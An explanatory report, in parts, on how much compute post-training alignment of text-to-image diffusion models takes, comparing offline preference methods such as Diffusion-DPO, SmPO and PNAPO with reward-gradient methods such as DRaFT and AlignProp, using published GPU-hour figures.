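# The compute cost of aligning text-to-image models after pre-training

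## What is computed when an image model is aligned, and how is the cost measured?

Text-to-image models are neural networks that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers usually train them in two stages. During pre-training, the network learns from a very large collection of captioned images. During post-training, which is typically much shorter, developers train the same network further so that its pictures suit its users. Post-training alignment is the part of this second stage that fits the model's outputs to human preferences, prompts or safety rules.

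Published figures for alignment compute range from under 50 hours on one GPU, for an academic method on a small model, to a share of the hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours that one company reports for a whole model. Comparing these figures requires some idea of what the GPUs compute in that time.

### How a model makes an image

The dominant image generators are diffusion models. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe the idea behind them: a fixed process gradually turns a training image into random noise, and a network learns to run that process backwards. Many recent models use a version with a short training rule, flow matching, which *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) sets out as follows. Take a training image x and some random noise ε of the same size, and mix them:

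xₜ = (1 − t) ε + t x, with t between 0 and 1.

The mixture is pure noise ε at t = 0 and the clean image x at t = 1. The velocity along the straight line between them is x − ε. The network receives the mixture, t and, in a text-to-image model, the prompt, and training reduces the squared error between its prediction and that velocity. Many pairs of image and noise could have produced the same mixture, so the best prediction is an average of their velocities.

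Generation takes many steps because of this averaging. Starting from pure noise, almost any picture that fits the prompt is still possible, and a single jump along the average velocity would produce something like a blur of them all. The sampler therefore moves a short distance, called a sampling step, then runs the network again on the slightly cleaner result and repeats. Layout and large shapes settle early, and fine detail settles late. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) used 40 steps per image in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, which requires at least 40 network passes (forward evaluations of the image model). Most systems work on a compressed version of the picture, which a separate decoder expands to full size once, at the end.

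Classifier-free guidance commonly doubles the number of passes. At each step the sampler runs the network with the prompt and again with an empty one, and exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + ω × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt).

Setting the guidance weight ω above 1 makes the picture follow the prompt more closely, but Lai and colleagues note that it usually reduces variety among the pictures. The same network can predict with and without the prompt because developers blank out the prompt for a fraction of the training examples, typically a tenth. Each guided step takes one pass with the prompt and one without, so an image with 40 guided steps takes 80 passes.

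*Diff-Instruct++* (Luo, 2024) defines a one-step generator as a network that takes random noise and a prompt and returns an image in a single forward pass. Developers commonly obtain such a generator by distillation, training a student network to reproduce the output distribution of a slower teacher. Needing only one pass per image matters a good deal for the compute used in alignment, because several alignment methods have to generate images continually during training.

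### What alignment tries to change

Pre-training fits a model to its data, which include many dull photographs and careless captions. Post-training then concentrates the model on the outputs people want. These should look good (composition, lighting, colour), follow the prompt (the right objects in the right number and arrangement), render any text legibly, and be safe. Luo lists toxic content among the faults of existing one-step generators, along with weak adherence to prompts and poor aesthetics. Improving one of these qualities does not necessarily improve the others. When McAllister and colleagues trained only on a human-preference score, an independent measure of prompt-following improved little.

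Nobody can write down a formula for a more beautiful picture, so developers use a reward model, a network that scores an image, usually together with its prompt, as a stand-in for human judgement. The raw material is the preference pair: two images for one prompt, with a label for the preferred one. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, give the usual way to turn such pairs into scores, the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that people prefer image A to image B at

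σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and r is the reward for each image given the prompt. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means about 73 per cent, and a lead of two about 88. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that people actually made are as probable as possible under this rule.

ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 are widely used reward models of this sort. A general vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, can also serve as the judge. McAllister and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL whether each image matched its caption, and computed the reward from how much more likely the model was to produce "Yes" than "No" as its next word. This approach doesn't require collecting new preference data, but it means running a large network on every image.

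### The shared objective

Most alignment methods start from one objective, or can at least be related to it:

maximise E[r(x, c)] − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref).

Here c is a prompt, x is an image the model produces for it, and E is the average over prompts and images. p is the distribution of the model in training, and p_ref is that of the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model or another pre-trained one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p / p_ref) over the trained model's images. It grows when the model often produces images that the reference would rarely produce. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

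During pre-training, the data determine a single best velocity field, and every update pulls the model towards it. McAllister and colleagues point out that a reward does not constrain the features it does not measure, so they drift. The penalty is meant to limit this drift. In experiments without it, all three of the rewards they tried reduced the variety of the pictures. Adding the penalty kept more of the variety but lowered scores on prompt-following and human preference. Some developers do not accept that trade-off and set the penalty's weight, β, to zero.

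The average reward and the divergence in the objective are both hard to compute. Estimating the average reward directly requires generating images with the model. Computing the divergence requires the probability of a given image, but a diffusion model can reach the same image along countless denoising paths, and Liu and colleagues call a sum over all of them intractable. Methods work around these problems by learning from a fixed set of images or preferences, by sending the reward's gradient back through the image model, by online reinforcement learning, or by distillation. Liu and colleagues rate the compute needed for reinforcement learning as "high" and for direct training on preferences as "moderate", which ranks the two methods but doesn't quantify the difference.

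### A formula for the cost

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* computes the cost of ordinary training as the operations in one forward and one backward pass, multiplied by the number of passes. Alignment may also have to produce its own training images and have them scored, which calls for some extra terms:

cost = updates × images per update × (passes to generate + passes to train + passes of auxiliary networks + reward scoring).

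An update is one change to the model's weights, which most papers call a training step. The number of passes to generate equals the number of sampling steps, doubled if the method uses guidance, and is zero for a method that works from stored images. The number of passes to train depends on how many of an image's denoising steps the method learns from. Auxiliary networks include the reference model and any helper network trained alongside the generator. They also include the text encoder, which converts prompts into numbers, unless it runs before training. Luo, for example, ran a large encoder over all the prompts in advance and stored the results. Reward scoring includes the decoder if the reward model needs a full-size picture.

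A training pass takes more compute than a forward pass, and by convention counts as three forward passes. Each layer performs one matrix multiplication in the forward direction and two in the backward direction, one to carry the error signal to the previous layer and one to calculate how its own weights should change. Epoch AI measured a 2:1 ratio of backward to forward computation, and found elsewhere that the ratio can range from 1:1 to 3:1, depending on the kind of layer, the batch size and the depth of the network.

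Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the compute needed for training. It freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a LoRA of rank 32 trains 64,000 numbers instead of a million. Frozen weights need no gradients, so LoRA nearly eliminates one of the two multiplications in the backward pass, and a training pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes rather than three. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* gives the same proportion, about 67 per cent of the compute of full fine-tuning. In practice the saving may be smaller. McAllister and colleagues timed a forward pass at 13.2 milliseconds and the backward pass with LoRA at 17.9, so a training pass took as long as 2.4 forward passes. One likely reason is that attention layers multiply activations by one another, and LoRA doesn't reduce that computation. LoRA also doesn't reduce the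 compute needed to generate images. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that in language models, LoRA has enough capacity for datasets of typical post-training size but performs worse than full fine-tuning on very large ones.

The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, and storing them all can exceed a processor's memory. With gradient checkpointing (or activation checkpointing), the program discards most of them and recomputes them when needed. This adds roughly one forward pass, bringing the total compute to the equivalent of about four forward passes for full training and about three for LoRA training. Processor hours include this repeated work, but *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) explains that the standard estimate of a model's training compute leaves it out.

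McAllister and colleagues published timings that can be used to check the whole formula. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with LoRA on every sampling step of every image, at 512 × 512 pixels and without guidance or the penalty, using Nvidia H200 processors.

| Part of the work | Time per use | In forward passes | Uses per image, 40 steps | Uses per image, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image model, forward | 13.2 ms | 1.0 | 80 | 20 |
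| Image model, backward | 17.9 ms | 1.4 | 40 | 10 |
| Decoder | 11.0 ms | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| PickScore | 18.8 ms | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Vision-language judge | 35.3 ms | 2.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Total time per image | | | 1.84 s | 0.51 s |

Half of the forward passes generate the image and half are used for training. Each training round used 864 images and made four updates, equivalent to 216 images per update, so the formula gives 4 × 216 × 1.84 seconds, or about 1,590 seconds, compared with a measured time of 1,626 seconds. Counting each training pass as three would have made the estimate about 18 per cent too high, which is a small error compared with the differences between methods.

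Decoding and scoring take under 4 per cent of the time at 40 steps and 13 per cent at 10. By the same timings, decoding and scoring an image from a one-step generator of this size would take longer than generating it and training on it. A penalty that ran the reference model once for every trained step would add 40 passes per image to the 40-step version, or 29 per cent.

### Units, and what they leave out

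Published work mostly reports cost in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour, so the figure means little without the processor type. *Compute FLOPs* lists peak speeds of 312 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's A100 and 989 trillion for its successor, the H100, which makes the H100 3.2 times as fast. It reads memory only 1.7 times as fast, so the number of A100-hours that one H100-hour replaces depends on what limits the job's speed. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that compares processors for running models by memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as arithmetic speed.

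GPU-hours also include whatever time the software wastes. Epoch AI found that most of the networks it measured used between 30 and 75 per cent of a processor's peak speed. McAllister and colleagues timed a rival method, Flow-GRPO, and found that it needed about 1,560 seconds of computation per round, but its official code took 2,737. That is an overhead of 75 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for their own program. A comparison in raw GPU-hours would have attributed the code's inefficiency to the method, so they also published an estimate with the overhead removed.

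Wall-clock time is the time that elapses from the start of a job to its end. Before any alignment, Luo distilled a one-step generator on four A100s in two days, which is 192 GPU-hours. If the work divided perfectly, 64 A100s would finish it in three hours and would still use 192 GPU-hours.

Counts of passes, updates or images do not depend on hardware or software, but they are ambiguous in other ways. A pass through a larger network takes more compute, roughly in proportion to its number of weights. Resolution matters even more. Most leading image models are now transformers, which *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) describes as processing a picture as a sequence of small units, or tokens. Doubling the width and height quadruples the number of tokens, and the part of the computation that relates every token to every other grows sixteenfold. Updates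 are even harder to compare. One alignment update in Luo's work uses a batch of 256 images, with one pass per image, whereas one update in the H200 experiments covers 8,640 denoising steps. Image counts can also hide differences in compute. In the two right-hand columns of the table, the same 864 images take 3.6 times as much compute at 40 steps as at 10. Some papers report only training steps, so McAllister and colleagues had to estimate the image counts of two older methods to plot them beside their own.

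The cost in money is GPU-hours multiplied by an hourly price, which varies with the provider and the date. Unlike a count of GPU-hours, it can also include human work. In one experiment in the H200 study, an author took the place of the reward model and compared 3,200 pairs of images by hand over about four hours.

Whatever unit is used, the total depends on which work is counted. Luo distils a one-step generator from a pre-trained diffusion model, then aligns it using an existing reward model. A figure for the alignment stage alone therefore omits the compute used for pre-training, distillation and training the reward model. The total also depends on whether trial runs are included. Luo aligned the generator under five combinations of guidance and reward strength. McAllister and colleagues tried three ways of adding randomness with three weightings each, and also searched for good settings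 for Flow-GRPO. Repeating the best recipe takes only one run, but the compute used to develop it includes all the trial runs and any that failed.

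## What does it cost to learn from a fixed set of images or preferences?

Offline training uses existing images instead of generating new ones during training. The program loads a stored image, adds noise to it and trains the network on the result. Each use of an image takes only a few network passes. Somebody still has to make, choose or label the images beforehand, and published totals usually leave that work out.

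### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning continues pre-training with the same loss on a smaller, better set of captioned images, so the alignment comes entirely from the choice of images. Each image takes one training pass, and the method needs no reward model or reference model.

Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) at Meta pre-trained their Emu model on 1.1 billion captioned images, then fine-tuned it on a few thousand that they had selected for visual quality. People preferred the fine-tuned model's images to the pre-trained model's in 82.9 per cent of comparisons.

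In *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, Cheng Xian, Li and colleagues (2025) used a stronger model's output instead of hand-picked images. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5), an open model from 2022, on one million images from a collection built around OpenAI's DALL·E 3. On one set of test prompts, the fine-tuned model's images scored higher than the original's on PickScore for 76 per cent of prompts, but for only 52 per cent on CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text. Prompt-following had therefore probably improved much less than appearance.

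Fine-tuning of this kind can also make a model worse. In *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared its effect on SD1.5 and on its larger successor, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). The training data came from Pick-a-Pic v2, a public dataset of 851,293 pairs of generated images. Users of a web application had marked the image they preferred in each pair. The table gives median scores on 3,200 test prompts.

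| Measure | SD1.5, original | SD1.5, fine-tuned | SDXL, original | SDXL, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 20.83 | 21.64 | 22.75 | 22.17 |
| HPSv2.1 | 23.61 | 28.60 | 28.45 | 28.39 |
| ImageReward | −0.078 | 0.738 | 0.881 | 0.756 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.390 | 5.725 | 6.114 | 5.989 |
| CLIP | 34.71 | 36.24 | 38.36 | 37.66 |

All five scores rose for SD1.5 and fell for SDXL. The likely reason is that fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate its data, and the dataset's images, which came from several models at various guidance weights, are mostly better than SD1.5's and worse than SDXL's. Consistent with this, the gap between the two models narrowed on every measure and almost closed on ImageReward. Hong, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference*, also found that fine-tuning SDXL on the preferred images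 alone lowered its scores, with HPSv2.1 falling from 30.0 to 29.6.

Image quality may not be the whole explanation. *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used images that each model had generated itself, which removes most of the quality gap. Supervised fine-tuning then raised all five scores slightly for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on the same 3,200 prompts. For FLUX.1-dev, a larger open model, it lowered the HPSv2.1 score from 30.50 to 29.99, even though the data had been labelled with HPSv2.1.

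### From preferences to denoising errors

A preference pair also contains an image that people liked less. A method that learns from the difference between the two images can, in principle, train a model to produce better images than either. On SDXL, where imitation failed, preference training on the same dataset raised the HPSv2.1 score from 28.45 to 30.06.

That method was Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023. It adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), a technique for language models, and it starts from two formulas in the previous section: the Bradley–Terry model, and the objective that rewards good images while penalizing divergence from a reference model. For a given prompt, the objective has an exact solution:

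p\*(x) = p_ref(x) × exp(r(x) / β) / Z.

Here Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal model is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. If one image's reward exceeds another's by β, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. Solving the same equation for the reward gives

r(x) = β log(p\*(x) / p_ref(x)) + β log Z.

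A model's probabilities therefore imply a reward, and training can adjust the model directly without a separate reward network. Put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model for a preferred image w and a rejected image l. Z is the same for both images, so it cancels:

P(w preferred to l) = σ(β log(p(w) / p_ref(w)) − β log(p(l) / p_ref(l))).

DPO minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability over the recorded choices. A language model can calculate p for any text. A diffusion model can't do so for a finished image, and Diffusion-DPO gets round this in several steps:

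1. It attaches the reward to the whole path from noise to image. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the log ratio becomes a sum over steps.
2. It estimates that sum from one randomly chosen step, multiplied by the number of steps. Averaging over steps outside the logarithm gives an upper bound on the original loss, and training minimizes the bound.
3. The formula calls for the path that the model itself would have taken to the stored image, which nobody can sample exactly. Diffusion-DPO substitutes a path made by adding random noise to the image.
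4. Each denoising step is a Gaussian distribution centred on a point that depends on the network's noise prediction. Comparing two such Gaussians of equal width comes down to comparing squared prediction errors.

For each image, let xₜ be its noisy version, ε the noise that went into it, and ε_θ and ε_ref the predictions of the trained and reference networks. Then define

d(x) = ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, c)‖² − ‖ε − ε_ref(xₜ, c)‖²,

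and the loss is

−log σ(−β′ (d(w) − d(l))).

The constant β′ combines β and the number of steps, so it has values such as 2,000 or 5,000 in practice. For flow-matching models, velocities replace noise.

When training begins, the two networks are identical, so both values of d are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the trained network gets better than the reference at denoising the preferred image, or worse at denoising the rejected one. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two values, it can also fall while both errors grow, if the rejected image's error grows faster. Several later methods add terms to prevent this.

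Adding noise takes no network pass. Each training pass through the trained network counts as three forward passes, and the reference network adds one, for a total of four per image and eight per pair. Counted the same way, the 40-step method timed in the previous section, which generates its own training images, takes 160 passes per image.

### How many GPU-hours the methods take

In 2025, Lu and colleagues published training times for several preference methods on Pick-a-Pic v2. The times are in hours on Nvidia's A800, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips.

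| Method | SDXL | SD1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 976 | 204.8 |
| Diffusion-KTO | – | 1,056 |
| MaPO | 834.4 | – |
| SmPO | 150.8 | 41.3 |

Diffusion-KTO learns from single images marked as good or bad, so it does not need pairs. Its loss passes the implied reward through a curve from Kahneman and Tversky's theory of how people value gains and losses. It runs a trained network and a reference network on each image, which takes the same four passes as Diffusion-DPO. Its total compute is five times as high, probably because of more training rather than more compute per image. With the extra training, it scored 28.28 on HPSv2.1, compared with 25.11 for Diffusion-DPO and 28.60 for plain supervised fine-tuning.

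Hong and colleagues' MaPO removes the reference model. Its loss has two parts. The first is the ordinary denoising loss on the preferred image, which keeps that image's error from growing. The second compares the preferred and rejected images using the function e / (exp(e) − 1), where e is the denoising error. This function flattens as e grows, so training pushes only weakly against a rejected image that the model already denoises badly.

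Without the reference model, each image needs three passes instead of four. Hong and colleagues used gradient checkpointing, which adds a pass to both methods, so the expected saving is one pass in five, or 20 per cent. On four A100s, they measured 14.5 per cent less time and 17.5 per cent less peak memory, and could fit 16 pairs on a processor instead of four. The MaPO total in the table is almost exactly 14.5 per cent below the DPO total, so it may have been calculated from this earlier result rather than measured separately.

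Hong and colleagues were less concerned with speed than with how a penalty for departing from the reference model hinders learning a style that the model rarely produces. They built sets of 1,000 pairs in which the preferred image was a cartoon or pixel art and the rejected one was realistic. GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose MaPO's results over those of Diffusion-DPO and supervised fine-tuning in at least 73 per cent of comparisons.

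### Replacing the random noise

SmPO uses about a fifth of Diffusion-DPO's GPU-hours on SD1.5 and under a sixth on SDXL. It differs from Diffusion-DPO in its preference labels and in how it makes the noisy images used for training.

Lu and colleagues changed the labels to reflect how close many choices are. They scored both images in every pair with PickScore, took the higher-scoring one as the winner, and converted the two scores into a probability q that people would prefer it. The loss multiplies β′ by γ(2q − 1), with γ set to 10. A pair with q = 0.6 gets a factor of 2, while a pair with equal scores gets a factor of zero and has no effect on training. They say this removes the need for manual annotation, but PickScore was itself trained on the human choices in Pick-a-Pic.

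SmPO's other change is to the substitution in step 3 of the derivation. Adding random noise to the stored picture produces a noisy image that the model might never have passed through on its way to that picture. SmPO instead uses inversion, which runs the sampler backwards from the finished image so that the noisy version lies close to a path the model would take. Each inversion step requires a network pass, and one further pass, called ReNoise, corrects the result.

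Lu and colleagues varied the maximum number of inversion steps on SD1.5:

| Inversion steps | A800 GPU-hours | PickScore | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.8 | 22.06 | 29.22 |
| 4 | 32.3 | 22.06 | 29.23 |
| 9 | 41.3 | 22.08 | 29.31 |
| 19 | 67.3 | 22.11 | 29.50 |

Each extra step adds about 2.3 GPU-hours and improves quality very little. The paper uses nine steps, but two steps give nearly the same scores with two-thirds of the compute. Applying classifier-free guidance during inversion raised compute from 41.3 to 70.3 GPU-hours and lowered the scores.

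Most of the improvement came from inversion. Adding it to Diffusion-DPO raised HPSv2.1 from 25.11 to 28.71. Adding ReNoise then raised it to 29.01, and smoothing the labels raised it to 29.31. HPSv2.1 is more informative than PickScore here because PickScore supplied the training labels.

SmPO needs more passes per image than Diffusion-DPO, so its lower total GPU-hours must come from training on fewer images or from faster code. Lu and colleagues attribute the lower total to more accurate estimates of preferences and paths. The ablation makes this plausible, but the GPU-hours alone can't confirm it because they also depend on when each run stopped.

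In 2026 the same group avoided the extra passes with PNAPO, a method for flow-matching models that stores the starting noise along with each generated image. Because these models' paths from noise to image are nearly straight, training can mix each image with its stored noise to get a point close to the true path. PNAPO also gives less weight to pairs with similar rewards, and halves β′ as training proceeds so that the reference model constrains the trained model less.

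Lu and colleagues compared PNAPO with Diffusion-DPO on Nvidia's H800, the equivalent variant of the H100. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, PNAPO took 20.8 GPU-hours and Diffusion-DPO took 249.6. On FLUX.1-dev, which they trained with LoRA, PNAPO took 35.2 and Diffusion-DPO took 422.4. Diffusion-DPO used exactly 12 times as many GPU-hours in both cases. Both methods use the same number of passes per update, so this saving, too, presumably comes from fewer updates.

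PNAPO also scored higher than Diffusion-DPO on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position. PNAPO raised FLUX.1-dev's score from 0.65 to 0.69, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 0.66. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium started at 0.68 and reached 0.73 with PNAPO and 0.69 with Diffusion-DPO. GenEval was not used in training, unlike HPSv2.1, which supplied the labels.

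### Pairs of captions and groups of images

Preference learning can also work with one image and two captions. Cheng Xian and colleagues used a language model to alter a correct caption so that it no longer matched the image, for example by changing "inside" to "outside". The edits changed objects, their attributes, their arrangement or the setting. Training then uses the Diffusion-DPO loss, with the same image paired once with the correct caption and once with the altered one. The trained and reference networks each process both captions, so an image takes about eight passes.

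Cheng Xian and colleagues applied this to SD1.5 after the supervised fine-tuning described above. The win rate over the original model rose from 76 to 83 per cent when judged by PickScore, and from 52 to 56 per cent when judged by CLIP. They call the method a "free lunch" because it needs no human preference labels, but it still needs good images and a language model to rewrite their captions. Training was unstable until they limited how far the loss could push the model away from the altered captions.

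With Pick-a-Pic's preferred images instead, the caption method did better than Diffusion-DPO in seven of eight comparisons. The caption version of KTO did worse than ordinary Diffusion-KTO, with an HPS win rate of 71 per cent compared with 84 per cent on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts. Human preferences apparently contain information that altered captions don't.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) extend the approach from pairs to groups in *GDRO*. They generated 16 images for each prompt with FLUX.1-dev, scored them all once, and trained offline on groups of six. Training converts the measured rewards into probabilities that each image is the best in its group, does the same with the rewards implied by the model, and moves the model's probabilities toward the measured ones. It then sets the top image aside and repeats the comparison among the rest. If the groups have two images and the size of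 the reward gap is ignored, the method reduces to Diffusion-DPO.

When Wang and colleagues trained with a relative loss, they observed that the probability of the worst image fell, as intended, but the probability of the best one fell too, and image quality suffered. They added an ordinary denoising loss on the best image to counter this. Training was stable with groups of four, six or eight images but unstable with groups of two. Diffusion-DPO, which they ran in the same framework, collapsed on both of their tasks.

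GDRO raised FLUX.1-dev's text-rendering score, measured by a text-recognition program, from 0.58 to 0.87 in 29.6 A100 GPU-hours. It raised the model's GenEval score from 0.62 to 0.85 in 68.4 GPU-hours. Flow-GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, took 59.73 GPU-hours to reach a similar score on text rendering and 250.27 GPU-hours on GenEval.

### What the totals leave out

SmPO's totals include the 5.3 GPU-hours that Lu and colleagues spent training PickScore, but not the work of collecting the 851,293 labelled pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2. At the pace of McAllister and colleagues' hand-labelling experiment, about 800 pairs an hour, labelling them would take more than 1,000 hours of human work. The images also had to be generated, and making one in 40 guided steps takes 20 times as much compute as using it once in Diffusion-DPO.

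Leaving out this compute is reasonable when many projects share an existing public dataset, but harder to justify when a method needs new images from the model it is about to train. For PNAPO, Lu and colleagues generated two images for each of 20,000 prompts in 50 unguided steps, or two million passes per model. Judging by timings for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which is similar to Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, this would take about 7 hours on an H200 at 512 × 512 pixels and roughly 30 at 1,024 × 1,024. The reported training total is 20.8 hours on an H800, and the paper does not specify whether that includes generation. If it doesn't, the total could more than double at the larger size. The Diffusion-DPO run would also need images, so the twelvefold advantage would shrink.

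The omission matters most for GDRO, an offline method meant to use less compute than the online method Flow-GRPO. For text rendering, GDRO's stored set contains 314,448 images from 19,653 prompts. Flow-GRPO reached the same score with about 92,000 images (160 updates of 576 images each), so GDRO generated about 3.4 times as many. For GenEval, GDRO generated 800,000 images, about twice Flow-GRPO's roughly 392,000.

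By a rough count, generating the stored images may have taken far more compute than training on them. Wang and colleagues used 28 sampling steps for evaluation. If they used the same number for the stored set, generating the text-rendering images took 8.8 million passes through the model. Training with LoRA used about 512 images in each of 300 updates, at three passes per image, for a total of less than half a million passes. Under that assumption, generation would have taken about 19 times as much compute as training, so the reported 29.6 GPU-hours almost certainly exclude it.

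Later training runs can reuse a stored set. Wang and colleagues tested several group sizes, penalty strengths and reward scalings on the text-rendering task, and an online method would have had to generate new images for every trial. Reuse across models is more limited. PNAPO cannot train Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on images from FLUX.1-dev, because the stored noise is specific to the model that made the images. Different models can train on the same ordinary preference pairs, but images that improve one model may be too poor to improve another, as SDXL's decline after supervised fine-tuning showed.

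## What does it cost to send the reward's gradient back through the image model?

A preference label records which of two images is better, but not how to improve either one. A reward model can supply that information, because a backward pass through it gives the score's gradient, which is how much the score would rise or fall if any given pixel changed slightly.

The same calculation can continue into the image model. Number the sampling steps down from 50 to 1, so that x₀ is the finished image, and write each step as

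xₜ₋₁ = aₜ xₜ + bₜ ε_θ(xₜ, c),

where aₜ and bₜ are fixed numbers and ε_θ is the network's prediction. If gₜ is the slope of the reward with respect to xₜ, the chain rule gives

gₜ = (aₜ I + bₜ Jₜ)ᵀ gₜ₋₁,

where I is the identity matrix and Jₜ is the matrix of derivatives of the network's prediction with respect to its input. At each step, the backward pass also calculates how the weights would have to change to move xₜ₋₁ in the direction of gₜ₋₁. Adding up these contributions gives the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights, and each update moves the weights a short distance along it.

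Training with the reward's gradient takes far fewer images than reinforcement learning, which uses only the score. Stable Diffusion compresses a 512 × 512 picture to 16,384 numbers, and a score alone doesn't show which of them to change. Reinforcement learning therefore requires generating varied images and averaging over the variations that scored well. A backward pass calculates from a single image how the score would change with each number. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) raised an aesthetic score more than 200 times as fast as DDPO, an early reinforcement learning method.

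### Why a long chain strains memory

Ordinary training stores the network's intermediate results for one sampling step at a time, but sending the reward's gradient back through the model requires keeping the results from every step until the reward model has scored the finished image. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimate that ordinary training of Stable Diffusion on one image takes about 20 gigabytes of memory. A chain of 50 steps would therefore need about a terabyte, while the largest A100 GPU has 80 gigabytes.

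A long chain can also make the gradient unstable, because the formula multiplies it by one matrix per step. If each matrix lengthened the gradient by 20 per cent, 50 steps would make it about 9,100 times as long. Clark and colleagues found that gradients exploded as they sent them back through more steps.

### Training on a single step

ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2023 together with the ImageReward model, sends the gradient through only one network pass. The sampler runs without storing intermediate results and stops at a randomly chosen late step. The network then predicts the clean image directly from that step, and the reward model scores the prediction. The sampler has to stop late because predictions from very noisy images are blurry, and reward models score blurry images unreliably. In the version Clark and colleagues tested, the sampler stopped within the last 20 of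 50 steps.

Their own method, DRaFT, runs every denoising step and scores the finished image. A variant called DRaFT-K sends the gradient back through only the last K steps. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with HPSv2 as the reward for 10,000 updates, using several values of K. The scores below are multiplied by 100 and are not comparable with the HPSv2.1 scores in the previous section.

| Training | HPSv2 score |
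|---|---|
| None | 26.95 |
| DRaFT, all 50 steps | 30.33 |
| DRaFT, last 30 | 31.16 |
| DRaFT, last 10 | 34.31 |
| DRaFT, last 5 | 35.00 |
| DRaFT, last 1 | 34.67 |
| ReFL | 34.27 |
| DRaFT-LV | 35.36 |

Training on the last step can change the whole image because every step uses the same weights. To check this, Clark and colleagues applied the trained LoRA weights during only part of the sampling. The images changed substantially only when the weights were active for at least the last 10 to 20 steps.

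DRaFT-LV gets more training out of each finished image by adding a little fresh noise, removing it in one network pass, scoring the result and sending the gradient back through that pass. Doing this twice per image made learning about twice as fast as sending the gradient through the last step alone, and used about 10 per cent more compute. A run of 10,000 updates with 16 images each took about 8 hours on 16 of Google's TPU v4 processors, or about 128 processor-hours. The TPU v4 has a slightly lower peak speed than the A100.

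### Recomputing the chain

Prabhudesai and colleagues wanted the gradient to reach the early steps too, because these determine a picture's content and layout. Their method, AlignProp, halves the memory requirement to about 500 gigabytes with LoRA, then reduces it to 15 gigabytes with gradient checkpointing, so the whole chain fits on one GPU.

Even with the memory problem solved, sending the gradient through all 50 steps made the model collapse within two epochs and produce the same image for every prompt. AlignProp therefore picks a random number of steps between 0 and 50 for each update and stops the gradient after that many.

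Sampling takes 50 forward passes through the network in every case. Each step that receives a gradient adds the equivalent of two more forward passes in full training, or about one with LoRA. Recomputation adds another forward pass per step, unless only a single step is trained.

| Steps that receive a gradient | Passes per image, full training | Passes per image, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| All 50, recomputed | 50 + 50 + 100 = 200 | 50 + 50 + 50 = 150 |
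| 25 on average, recomputed (AlignProp) | 50 + 25 + 50 = 125 | 50 + 25 + 25 = 100 |
| Last step only | 50 + 2 = 52 | 50 + 1 = 51 |
| Last step and two re-noised copies (DRaFT-LV) | 52 + 6 = 58 | 51 + 4 = 55 |

Guidance doubles all these figures. Sending the gradient back through only the last step removes nearly all of the backward computation but reduces the total only by a factor of three or four, because the model still has to generate the image. Even then, each image takes about 13 times as many passes as in Diffusion-DPO, which trains on stored images.

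The two groups disagree about where to cut the gradient. After 100 epochs of training on HPSv2, AlignProp scored 33.0 with a random cut, 31.4 with the last 10 steps and 29.1 with the last step, whereas Clark and colleagues got their best results with five steps or fewer. Prabhudesai and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high, which may have suited one setting better than another. They also compared equal numbers of epochs, and by the count above, an epoch of last-step training takes about half as much compute as one with random cuts. The full gradient did badly in both studies, although in theory a longer chain gives a more accurate gradient. *Reward Score Matching* (2026), which puts many of these methods into one framework, describes the full gradient as unbiased and DRaFT-K as giving up that property to save memory.

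In AlignProp's best-known result, from 2023, it reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 (28 on the scale used here) in 48 minutes on four A100s, while DDPO needed about 23 hours. That is 3.2 GPU-hours against about 92. But the target was low, since the original model already scored 2.74 on the training prompts and 2.86 on the test prompts, so the times measure how long each method took to make a small improvement. The difference was much larger after 100 epochs, when AlignProp scored 3.30 on the training prompts and DDPO scored 2.87.

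### Shortening the chain

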